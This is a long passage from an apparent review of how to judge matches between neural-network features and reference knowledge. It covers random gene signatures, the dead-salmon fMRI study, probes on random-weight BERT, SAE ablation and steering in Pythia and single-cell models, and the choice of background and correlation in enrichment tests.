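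Replication is a better argument. Liu and colleagues noted that the three unrelated signatures had succeeded in only one group of patients, so they tested the social-defeat signature in other groups. Its hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two halves, had been 2.4 in the Dutch patients. In three new comparisons it was about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, where 1 means no difference. Against 1,000 random signatures, it ranked 124th, 363rd and 368th, while their own signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd.

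These comparisons used only patients with HER2-positive tumours, which make up about a fifth of breast cancers. Venet and colleagues note that proliferation predicts survival mainly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, which many HER2-positive tumours lack. A signature that works by tracking proliferation might therefore fail in these patients and still replicate in a more typical group. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their analysis on a second, broader group of patients, where 45% to 52% of the signatures in the public collection predicted outcome, depending on how they measured it, which is lower than 67% but still far above 5%.

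Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, tested replication more directly. In 17 of 34 cancer data sets, random sets of 64 genes predicted survival more often than expected by chance. Shimoni then split the patients in each of these data sets at random and tested the same gene sets in both halves. For bladder cancer, 28% of the random sets were significant in each half on average, and 12% were significant in both. For breast cancer, the figures were 13% and 3%. Replication therefore removes many random signatures, but the share that pass twice is still well above the 0.25% expected by chance. Testing on patients from different hospitals would be harder to pass and may remove more.

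Shimoni also found that adjusting for proliferation usually didn't remove the problem, but dividing the patients into subtypes worked better. If a data set mixes two kinds of tumour with different survival rates, thousands of genes will differ between them, and almost any list of genes will separate the patients. After Shimoni grouped similar patients together, 65 of 106 groups no longer showed the effect. Smaller groups have less statistical power, but this explains only part of the change, since 32 of 106 random groups of the same sizes lost the effect.

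Researchers can also routinely test a signature against random ones. In *Significance Analysis of Prognostic Signatures*, Beck, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) require a gene set to separate patients with different survival (the usual test), to do so better than random gene sets, and to contain an unusual number of genes that predict survival individually. Of 5,320 gene sets tested in breast cancer, 1,510 passed the usual test, but only 755 did better than random sets, and 564 met all three requirements. Chance alone would let about 266 sets beat the random ones, so the data contain a real signal, but the usual test greatly exaggerates it. Proliferation may account for much of the remaining signal, since several of the highest-ranked sets concern cell division.

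Beck and colleagues' analysis also shows why direction is worth checking. The public collection described one gene set as more active in patients who do well. They found the opposite in the data, and when they looked up the original publication, they found that the collection had the label backwards. A test that ignored direction would have counted this set as matching its incorrect label.

*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) reports that, with an empirical p-value, published signatures do beat random ones and most random ones are not significant. An empirical p-value is normally the share of random signatures that do at least as well as the one being tested, so about 95% of random signatures cannot be significant at the 0.05 level. The result therefore supports the comparison that Venet and colleagues recommended more than it contradicts their finding.

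For each of 48 published signatures, Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, removed the signature's genes from the data, along with the genes that take part in the same biological processes according to the Gene Ontology. Random sets drawn from the remaining genes could predict survival just as well. This shows that a signature's ability to predict survival can't be the reason to believe the mechanism proposed for it. Manjang and colleagues conclude that none of the signatures has a sensible biological meaning, which goes too far, because a proposed mechanism can be real even if unrelated genes predict survival equally well.

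### The dead salmon

Neuroscience has a more famous example of a convincing result from a system that could not have produced it. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in thousands of small volumes called voxels. For a 2009 poster titled *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

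Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels, using a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With so many tests, about eight should pass by chance. Some were also likely to be next to each other, since neighbouring voxels have similar signals and standard processing blurs them together. When the researchers corrected for multiple testing, no voxels remained, even at an allowed error rate of 25%.

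The mistake was common at the time. In a later article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues report that only 60% to 75% of the relevant 2008 studies in five journals had corrected for multiple testing. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. Some researchers corrected certain comparisons and not others, depending on the results. Bennett and colleagues also warn that correction doesn't solve every statistical problem. If researchers choose voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then report that correlation from the same data, it will be too high even if they corrected the first step carefully.

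### A language model with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) applies the idea to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for a case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and it collects such cases for most of the main interpretability methods. Maps of the pixels an image model relies on can look plausible even when the model's weights have been randomised, and researchers have found apparently meaningful SAE features and circuits in random networks.

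The paper's own demonstration ran BERT, a language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each layer, the analysis averaged the activations over the words of each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied, and correlated each direction with the labels. Several correlations had p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the labels better than guessing, even though BERT itself had not been trained on any language.

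The two results have different causes. The correlations, like the salmon's voxels, came from many tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. The omission was deliberate, and according to the paper the correlations probably would not survive a correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. The random BERT, like the shuffled ESM-2, still receives its input, so a probe can learn which words go with positive reviews. The probe is therefore using real information, but that information comes from the input rather than from training.

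A second experiment trained sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences, using the ordinary trained BERT and 100 versions with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, which many researchers would have reported as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger or more sensitive experiment might have detected a difference. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but doing better than guessing is poor evidence that it has.

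In another test, probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on the trained model than on the random ones only in the middle layers. Individual words carry much of this information, and a random network passes it on.

Some matches pass such a test. In Simon and Zou's shuffled ESM-2, features still matched amino acids, but none matched a binding site or a domain. The sceptical argument is therefore strong for properties that one can read directly from the input, but much weaker for labels that depend on how the parts of a sequence fit together.

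### Which errors a correction can fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong. Each can also affect a match with reference knowledge:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices, such as the data sample, the random starting point of training or the number of tests. A feature may match a rare label only because it was the best of 10,000.
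- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. If a feature responds to barrel-shaped proteins in general but the database has labels only for particular families, the best available label will still be wrong.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A feature may fire on exactly the residues that two different hypotheses predict.
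- Mismatch between measure and claim includes reporting that a network uses information when the test showed only that its activations contain it.

A multiple-testing correction fixes only part of the first problem. It accounts for the number of features and labels a researcher tried, but not for the different features that a second SAE, trained from a different starting point, might have found. It also doesn't address a poor set of labels, rival explanations or a claim that goes beyond the measurement. In the BERT demonstration, it would correct the correlations but wouldn't justify inferring what the network computes from what a probe can read.

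The paper suggests that comparisons with wholly or partly randomised networks can address much of the mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. This seems too optimistic when a finding matches a known mechanism, because such a comparison can't show that a network uses what it learned.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because more data and better statistics may not help decide between rival explanations. However, its framework exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from having to eliminate these rivals. A biologist can therefore use a feature to choose which residues to test in the laboratory without first ruling out every other explanation of why it fires there.

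## The case that agreement shows association and interventions must show mechanism

Researchers who hold the third position think that even a well-controlled match shows only an association. A feature may match binding sites far more often than any random or untrained feature would, while the network makes its predictions without it. They think many features could be like a car's speedometer, which agrees with the car's speed almost perfectly, and not by chance, but can be removed without slowing the car. On this view, to show a mechanism, researchers have to test something else that should be true if the feature does what its label says.

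*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing three properties of a feature by intervention. A feature is necessary if removing it also removes the concept from the network's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the matching behaviour, and specific if its effect corresponds to that concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly requires that, for claims about a feature's role, "a targeted intervention produces the predicted behavioral effect". The researcher therefore has to know what effect to predict. This is easy for a feature that supposedly helps a language model predict a particular word, but much harder for a binding-site feature.

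### Three rates for judging a test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* provides the most direct experimental support for this position. It separates a descriptive test, which measures a property such as enrichment, from a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the claim is true. It then defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the descriptive test.
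- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

The positive acceptance rate is necessary because a test that rejected everything would have a perfect null acceptance rate of zero. If the chosen candidates are representative, the positive rate divided by the null rate is the likelihood ratio for a match. This ratio can't replace the consequence agreement rate, which concerns a different claim from the one the descriptive test measures.

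An experiment on ESM-2 shows how a descriptive test can fail. It tested the claim that a particular mapping translates the activations of one version of ESM-2 into those of another. The descriptive test accepted a mapping if it predicted the second network's activations well, or if the two sets of activations scored as similar on a standard measure. It accepted 12 of 15 nulls. The similarity measure doesn't depend on the mapping, so even a randomly rotated mapping kept its high score, and more data wouldn't have helped.

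For the consequence test, the researchers changed the first network's activations at one position, carried the change through the mapping into the second network, and checked whether both networks' predictions shifted in the same way. With this test added, they rejected every null and still accepted the positive controls in all six evaluations.

A defender of matching could reply that the descriptive test was a bad one. That objection is weaker for the study's SAE experiment, because its descriptive test rejected every null.

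### Ablating the enriched features

The researchers used two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and trained SAEs on two layers of each. They then tested the features as follows:

1. They divided the text into three parts, so that they trained the SAEs, labelled the features and tested the labels on different text.
2. They labelled each feature with a token (a word or part of a word) that came next unusually often when the feature fired. If a token makes up 0.1% of the text but 5% of the tokens that follow the feature's firing, its enrichment is 50. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4.
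3. They took the 150 most enriched features in each of the four layers and subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations.
4. They measured how much worse the network became at predicting the labelled token, and how much worse it became at predicting everything else.

The specificity score for a feature f with label C is

S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) ÷ SE(ΔL_C − ΔL_other)

where ΔL_C is the increase in the network's prediction error at positions where C comes next, ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. The label counted as supported if S_f was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. A feature with no special effect on its labelled token would score above 1.96 about 2.5% of the time.

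The enrichment test rejected all 16 nulls, but ablation supported only 45% of the 405 enriched features that the researchers could test. The rate rose to just 55% for the ten most enriched features. Ablation supported 0.5% of matched controls, which were features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different label. The researchers tested these controls on the enriched feature's token.

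Rejecting all 16 nulls is limited evidence for the enrichment test, as the study acknowledges. None scored above 1.2, far below the threshold of 4. Some nulls were the directions of highly enriched features with noise added. The original features had enrichments of at least 137, but the noise removed almost all of that enrichment. In an earlier run with a different definition of the label, one of these nulls scored 69 and passed. The study also doesn't report how often the test accepts genuine features, so we don't know how many it would miss.

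The controls were also easy to beat. The 0.005 rate comes from giving each feature three controls and counting a success only when most of them passed. With one control per feature, the rate was 0.02, about what chance would produce. A control with a different label may also seldom fire just before the enriched feature's token, and removing a feature has no direct effect where it is inactive. A harder control would fire in the same places for a different reason. The comparison is good evidence that enriched features affect predictions of their labelled tokens more than unrelated features do, but some of that difference is due to where the features fire.

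The 405 features remained from the 600 most enriched. For 191 of the others, the labelled token was too rare in the test text to check. Of these, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the test text. Almost a fifth of the 600 features had therefore matched a quirk of that article. If we count the untestable features as failures, the consequence agreement rate falls to 0.31.

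Before their first run with matched controls, the researchers committed to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval for the difference included zero. They changed several parts of the analysis after they knew the result, but these changes did not create the finding. The first run had already given rates of 0.46 for enriched features and 0.07 for controls, and the supported share hardly changed afterward. The final confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.29 to 0.58.

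### Why a failed ablation doesn't prove a feature inert

The features that failed may be mislabelled, or the ablation test may have missed their effects. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers used a positive control. For each labelled token, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the network's preference for that token. Ablating this direction should damage predictions of the token, so a good test should detect the damage.

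The test detected 0.90 of these directions in the two Pythia-160M layers, but only 0.55 and 0.07 in the two Pythia-410M layers. In the worst layer, ablation usually damaged predictions of the labelled token less than other predictions, so the positive control had failed. The test could still detect some effects there, since it supported 0.42 of the enriched features, but the researchers could no longer measure how many real effects it missed.

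In the Pythia-160M layers, ablation supported 40% of the enriched features. If it detected 90% of real effects and produced no false positives, the true share would be about 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90). That estimate is probably too low, because the researchers chose control directions with a strong effect on the token. Ordinary features have weaker effects, which the test is likely to miss more often. The researchers also used the same score to decide which layers had valid controls, which may make the test look more sensitive than it is.

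The researchers then did the opposite, activating features where they were normally inactive. This supported the labels of 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the labels. The activation test had no matched controls, so it is weaker evidence than the ablation result. It does show that a feature can look unnecessary under ablation and still push the network towards its labelled token.

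Redundancy could explain this. Suppose a network predicts a token whenever the sum of two features is above 0.5, and on relevant inputs each feature contributes 1. Removing one feature leaves a sum of 1, so the network still predicts the token. On inputs where both features are inactive, activating one raises the sum from 0 to 1, so the network starts predicting the token. Either feature is therefore sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the same thing can happen with any number of redundant components above one. It also shows that, without further assumptions, the size of the effect from removing a component doesn't limit the size of the effect from activating it, or vice versa.

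Experiments on trained networks have found this kind of redundancy. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated related features of Geneformer together. The combined effect of two features was about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three it was about 59%. In a language model from the Qwen family, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features, any one of which the model could do without. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 outputs kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes where the ingredients should be, compared with none of 360 when they suppressed other, similar sets of three features. Ablating the three features separately would not have revealed their shared role.

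*Many Are My Names* (2026) avoids ablation for this reason and instead uses steering, which pushes the activations along a feature's direction. But steering can take a network far outside its normal range, and its effect can depend on its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a feature of the language model Gemma that was labeled as the model disclaiming being human. When they steered against it at moderate strength, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. However, every reply also used a collective "we", which hardly any had done before and nobody could have predicted from the label.

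Activating part of a network and getting the expected behavior is weaker evidence of mechanism than it may seem. Pushing a car makes it move, but that isn't how it normally moves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* likewise distinguishes what a manipulation does from how the unmodified network works. Even when an intervention mimics normal activity, its result may be consistent with several mechanisms. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) makes this argument about experiments that change a network at a single site.

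### A match with the truth that fails under ablation

When an ablation fails in a real network, the cause may be a wrong database label. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, removed this uncertainty by using a toy network whose true features were known. The network had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions and stored 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction was almost parallel to it, whether the two pointed the same way or opposite ways.

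In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features were inert, meaning the matching SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert. Some of these matches had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1.

This can happen because the toy network sometimes stores two features in opposite directions along one line. A single SAE direction then matches both, but it fires only for the feature that points the same way, so ablating it has no effect on the other. Steering along that line still controls the other feature very precisely. The ablation and steering results are both correct, but each is incomplete on its own.

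This failure can't affect most of the protein matches, because Simon and Zou matched features by where they fire, and a feature that never fires on binding sites could not have matched them. The failure is more relevant to studies that compare directions. Bal tested a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 on 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching direction, and one of those directions was inert.

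### An atlas of features in single-cell models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, by Ihor Kendiukhov, is the largest biological example of the gap between agreement and mechanism. It presents an atlas of SAE features from every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of its genes ordered by activity, so its features fire on genes, much as ESM-2's features fire on residues.

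Kendiukhov found 82,525 active features in Geneformer's 18 layers and labelled them by enrichment analysis. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested them for over-represented labels in five databases, including the Gene Ontology and TRRUST. In Geneformer, 52.4% of the features had at least one significant label, compared with 31.0% of 24,527 features in scGPT.

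A significant label may describe only a few of a feature's top genes. If a label covers 100 of 15,000 genes, four of them will appear among 20 random genes about once in 100,000 tries. Four labeled genes in a feature's top 20 would therefore be highly significant, even though the other 16 don't have the label. Annotated features in Geneformer have almost eight labels each on average, so "annotated" means that the top genes are unusual in some way, not that the feature represents one known process.

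The atlas doesn't give an annotation rate for random sets of 20 genes or for a network with random weights. Without these rates, we can't calculate how strongly the 52.4% supports the claim that Geneformer learned biology. The closest comparison is with 189 features that lie along the main directions in which the activations vary. Only 14.3% of them had a label, so features don't get labels automatically. But these features also come from the trained network, so they aren't a null model.

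### Ablation in the atlas

Kendiukhov next ablated 50 richly annotated features in one layer of Geneformer. For each, he measured how much the output changed for genes with the feature's label, and divided this by the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 ratios were above 2. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are causally specific to their biology.

I would be less confident, because the ratio should be above 1 even when the label is wrong. A feature is labeled from the genes on which it fires most strongly. Ablating it can directly change activations only where it fires, so the damage will tend to fall on those genes whatever the feature represents. The atlas doesn't include control features to show how large this effect alone would make the ratio.

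The ratio is also unstable. The top feature scored 114.5 because its ablation changed the output by 0.208 for labelled genes and by only about 0.002 for the rest, and a slightly larger change in the other genes would have cut the score drastically. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first used a similar ratio but dropped it after one feature scored 1,644. The atlas's ratio also doesn't show whether the output rose or fell. Ablating one of the top ten features increased the output for its labelled genes, while ablating the other nine reduced it.

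Kendiukhov's ablation also removed more than the target feature, because it replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. The SAE for that layer captures 81.6% of the variation in the activations, so the replacement discarded the other 18.4%. Unless the comparison run discarded it too, the measured change combines the effect of removing the feature with the effect of losing that 18.4%. The Pythia experiment avoided this problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution.

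In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98 and none of the 50 features reached 2. However, Kendiukhov hadn't saved the cells' gene activity values and had to give every gene a value of 1. Features that respond to differences in activity could hardly behave normally with such inputs. A positive control would have shown whether the test could detect anything under these conditions. Without one, the result is very weak evidence that the network doesn't use its features.

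Annotating features by matching them to a database also did little to identify the most influential ones. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features in another layer of Geneformer and counted how many later features changed. Of the 20 features with the most widespread effects, 12 were annotated, when about 11 would be expected from the overall annotation rate of 53.8%.

Interventions are still open to easy agreement if researchers judge the results by another match. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features and traced which others changed. In 52.9% of the links between annotated features, the two features shared at least one label. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance because there are thousands of possible labels. But the study ablated features chosen for being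 well annotated, and some linked pairs share more than 100 labels, so one shared label is an easy criterion to meet. The share rose to about 69% with SAEs trained on more kinds of tissue and stayed there on different cells, so it depends heavily on the SAE. The ablations show that one feature affects another, but the biological interpretation of that link still depends on matching labels.

### Knocking down genes in real cells

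Ablation tests whether Geneformer uses a feature. It can't show whether the feature corresponds to a mechanism in cells, because a network could rely heavily on genes that are merely active together. To test this, the atlas uses CRISPRi, an intervention on the cells themselves that reduces the activity of a chosen gene (a knockdown). If Geneformer had features for what a transcription factor controls, knocking down that factor should change features whose top genes are its known targets.

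Kendiukhov used published data on knockdowns of 48 transcription factors and 52 other genes in K562 leukaemia cells. He passed 20 cells for each knockdown through Geneformer and compared their features with those of untreated cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 knockdowns. But the changed features matched the targets listed in TRRUST for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

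Even the three successes may be luck. If the test used the conventional threshold of 0.05, about 2.4 of 48 factors would pass by chance. Kendiukhov then trained new SAEs on cells from several tissues, and 5 of 48 factors passed, but none of the original three was among them. Real regulatory features would probably have given more consistent results.

The 92% is also hard to interpret because the atlas doesn't report how often features differ between two groups of untreated cells. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* reports that only 51% of knockdowns in human stem cells had a significant effect on any other gene. The cells, targets and statistics were different, and a feature may detect a shift spread over many genes that no single gene shows clearly. But some of the 92% could also be ordinary variation between small groups of cells.

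### Is the model, the SAE or the database to blame?

The atlas concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck, because training the SAEs on more varied cells barely helped. That result makes it less likely that the problem was too few kinds of cell in the original SAEs' training data. But the new SAEs had the same size and design as the old ones, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that this design is only one of many possible. Geneformer might represent a factor's targets in a way that these SAEs split across many features, in which case no single feature's top 20 genes would match.

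The failure could also be due to TRRUST. It lists only about ten targets per factor, so a feature could respond to real targets that the database doesn't include. Its entries come from experiments in many cell types, and a factor may not control the same genes in K562. Other databases have similar problems. *Specifying cellular context of transcription factor regulons* compared several collections of targets in four cell lines, including K562. Two widely used collections shared at most 15% of their interactions with the others, though for one of them this was mainly because it was much smaller.

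Even a correct list of targets may not predict what happens after a knockdown. In yeast, researchers have compared the genes a transcription factor binds with the genes whose expression changes when they delete it. *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* reports an average overlap of only 4%, and *Dual threshold optimization and network inference reveal convergent evidence* cites 3% to 5%. One explanation is that other factors take over, which is the same kind of redundancy that makes ablation unreliable in neural networks. TRRUST's targets should overlap more with the genes that change, because its curators looked for evidence of regulation and not just binding. Still, it would be unfair to expect features to follow a pattern that cells don't show.

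Two other results suggest that the database isn't the whole explanation. In *Causal Circuit Tracing*, Kendiukhov compared links between features with the measured effects of knockdowns, without relying on TRRUST. For 36 of 599 genes, the predictions were significantly enriched for genes that changed, but chance alone would give about 30. The predicted direction of change was right in 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, a little above 50%, but 50% may not be the right baseline. If 80% of the predictions and 61% of the measured changes were decreases, for example, the two would agree about 57% of the time even if they were unrelated.

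This comparison still depends on SAE features, and it turns each link between two features into many gene pairs, which is a crude way to predict regulation. The other result doesn't use SAEs. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that Geneformer's attention weights generally added nothing to simpler predictors of knockdown effects. Together, these results make it plausible that Geneformer learned mostly which genes are active together. But the 3 of 48 is still not a good measure of how much regulation it learned, because gaps in TRRUST and redundancy in the cells could have produced a low number even for a much better model.

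A positive control could separate these explanations. *Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge* describes one for databases of transcription factor targets. It checks how well each database accounts for the measured changes in other genes across 388 experiments that clearly reduced a transcription factor's activity. The equivalent for the atlas would be to run its enrichment test on the measured gene activity of the same K562 cells, with no network involved. If the genes that changed matched TRRUST for only a few of the 48 factors, the test could not have given Geneformer a much higher score. If they matched for most factors, the problem would be in Geneformer or the SAEs, and a probe trained on the full activations could help show which.

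## How to calculate the agreement expected by chance

Defenders and critics of matching disagree first about how many matches to expect by chance. Geneticists usually calculate this with a standard formula, which Kendiukhov also used to label the features of Geneformer. The formula assumes that every gene is equally likely to be selected, regardless of which others are selected. Genes, residues and words don't meet this assumption, so the formula can make a fairly common coincidence look like a one-in-24,000 event.

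### The over-representation test

Suppose that four of a feature's 20 top genes carry the label "DNA replication". To work out whether four is surprising, a researcher needs these numbers:

- N, the number of genes in the background set
- K, the number of background genes that carry the label
- n, the number of genes on the feature's list (here 20)
- k, the number of genes on the list that carry the label (here 4)

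If the list were a random draw from the background set, the probability that it contains at least k labelled genes would be

P(X ≥ k) = Σ [C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i)] ÷ C(N, n), for i from k up to the smaller of n and K

Here X is the number of labelled genes in a random draw, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. So C(N, n) is the number of possible lists, and the product in square brackets is the number of those lists with exactly i labelled genes. This is the hypergeometric test, also called the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test.

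With a background of 20,000 genes, roughly the number of protein-coding genes in the human genome, and 200 labelled genes among them, the counts are:

| | In the feature's top 20 | Not in the top 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Not labelled | 16 | 19,784 | 19,800 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

A random list would contain 20 × 200 ÷ 20,000 = 0.2 labelled genes on average. The probability of exactly four is 0.0000402, and of five or more, 0.0000013. The probability of at least four is therefore 0.0000415, or about one in 24,000.

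But Geneformer doesn't receive 20,000 genes at a time. According to *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, the input for each leukaemia cell contained 2,028 genes on average. Suppose the background is 2,000 genes, of which 150 carry the label. A random list now contains 1.5 labelled genes on average. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three labelled genes are 0.209, 0.342, 0.264 and 0.128, which add up to 0.943. The probability of four or more is therefore 0.057, so about one random list in 17 would do as well as this feature. The feature would need eight labelled genes to be about as surprising as it seemed with four against a background of 20,000.

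The result changed because the label covers 7.5% of the genes in the input but only 1% of the genome. The size of the background has little effect by itself. If only 20 of the 2,000 genes carried the label, the same 1% as in the whole genome, the probability would be 0.00003, close to the original figure. A whole-genome background therefore exaggerates the evidence mainly for labels that are more common among the genes the cells use than in the genome. In a fast-growing leukaemia cell line, DNA replication is likely to be one of them.

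Kendiukhov describes the test used for the atlas but doesn't specify its background set. A background of 2,000 genes would be too small, because cells differ in the genes they use, and any gene that occurred in some of them could have reached a feature's top 20. With a background of 8,000 genes, 180 of them labelled, the p-value would be about 0.0009. Depending on the background, the same four genes can give a p-value anywhere between 0.06 and 0.00004, and readers can't tell how many of the atlas's features were annotated only because of the background used.

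### Choosing the background set

Genetics studies commonly omit the background set. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) examined 235 enrichment analyses from 186 open-access articles published in 2019. Of the analyses that used an over-representation test, 95% had an unsuitable background or didn't describe a suitable one. In 43% of analyses, the researchers hadn't corrected for multiple testing. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, quality had almost no relation to a journal's rank or an article's citations.

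The 95% includes analyses that didn't report their background as well as those that used a wrong one, so some of them may have been sound. To find out how much a wrong background matters, Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven experiments that had each detected only about 38% of the known genes. They ran the test once with the detected genes as background and once with all known genes. On average, only 44% of the categories found by either run appeared in both.

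Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, describe three reasons why a gene list may differ from the genome whatever the experiment was about:

- **Technology bias:** A measuring device covers some kinds of gene better than others. On one common gene chip, genes linked to acetylation (a chemical modification of proteins) are so over-represented that comparing the chip's contents with the genome gives p < 7 × 10⁻⁵¹.
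- **Detection bias:** Some genes are hard to measure reliably, and a few never show a change.
- **Biological bias:** Each tissue uses its own specialised set of genes.

They describe a study that compared muscle biopsies from before and after bed rest. The researchers produced their gene list with about 40,000 uncorrected tests, found that it was enriched for metabolism and protein pathways, and took this as a sign that the list was accurate. But muscle uses many such genes anyway, so almost any list of muscle genes would have shown similar enrichment when compared with a general database, even one full of false positives.

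Replication doesn't expose this kind of error. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* reports simulations that used every known gene as the background instead of only the detected genes, and some gene sets, including ones related to cancer, were false positives in all 100 runs. A researcher who saw the same cancer label in repeated experiments would probably trust it more each time.

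The same biases can affect features in single-cell models. scGPT, for instance, receives at most 1,200 genes per cell, sorted from most to least active. A gene that never ranks among a cell's 1,200 most active can't activate any feature, so it doesn't belong in the background. For SAEs trained on several tissues, the background should be wider. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* accepts even the whole genome for gene lists drawn from different tissues, where a better background may be hard to define.

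Software can also change the background without notifying the user. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) found that some tools remove every gene without an annotation from the background. A researcher who chooses the right background may therefore get a result calculated with a different one.

A more cautious approach is to leave out labels that the data couldn't have revealed. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features from image models with the locations of different cell types in tissue. They identified each cell type by a few marker genes, but their measurements covered only about 280 to 5,000 genes, depending on the tissue section. They therefore scored a cell type only on sections where all its marker genes had been measured. This kept them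 from treating a cell type as absent because its markers hadn't been measured, but it also meant they couldn't score fibroblasts or liver cells at all.

### When genes rise and fall together

Even with the right background, the formula assumes that genes enter the list independently. Genes with a shared function are often active together, so they tend to enter a list together. Suppose that genes always came in groups of four and that a label covered whole groups. A list of 20 genes would then contain five groups. If 1% of groups carried the label, the probability of drawing at least one labelled group would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The formula would still put the probability of at least four labelled genes at 0.00004.

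Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, measured this effect with simulated experiments. Each experiment compared two groups of ten people on 10,000 genes, divided into 100 sets of 100. No gene truly differed between the groups, so every significant set was a false positive. They varied only the correlation between genes in the same set:

| Correlation within a set | False positives at a 5% threshold | At 0.1% | At 0.0001% |
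|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.058% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 11% | 7.5% |

Without correlation, the test was slightly too strict. At a correlation of 0.5, results that should have occurred once in a million tries occurred 18,000 times in a million. The error is worst for the smallest p-values, which survive a correction for multiple testing and which researchers find most convincing, so a stricter threshold offers little protection. The simulation used the same correlation for every pair of genes in a set, which is simpler than real data, but the reason for the error is general.

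Goeman and Bühlmann attribute these false positives to the choice of what to shuffle. The hypergeometric formula is equivalent to shuffling the labels among the genes, which breaks up groups of related genes. A researcher can instead shuffle the phenotype, the property being studied, such as which people are patients and which are healthy. This keeps each person's gene measurements together, so correlated genes stay correlated in the shuffled data, and the null model includes the false positives they cause.

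The two kinds of shuffling also correspond to different replications. A p-value from shuffling genes describes what would happen if someone measured new genes in the same people, while one from shuffling people describes what would happen with the same genes in new people, which is how biologists would normally repeat an experiment. Goeman and Bühlmann discuss an extreme case, in which the developers of one gene-shuffling method had written that it could give statistically meaningful results from a single pair of samples, without any experimental replication. That was correct, but the results would apply only to that pair.

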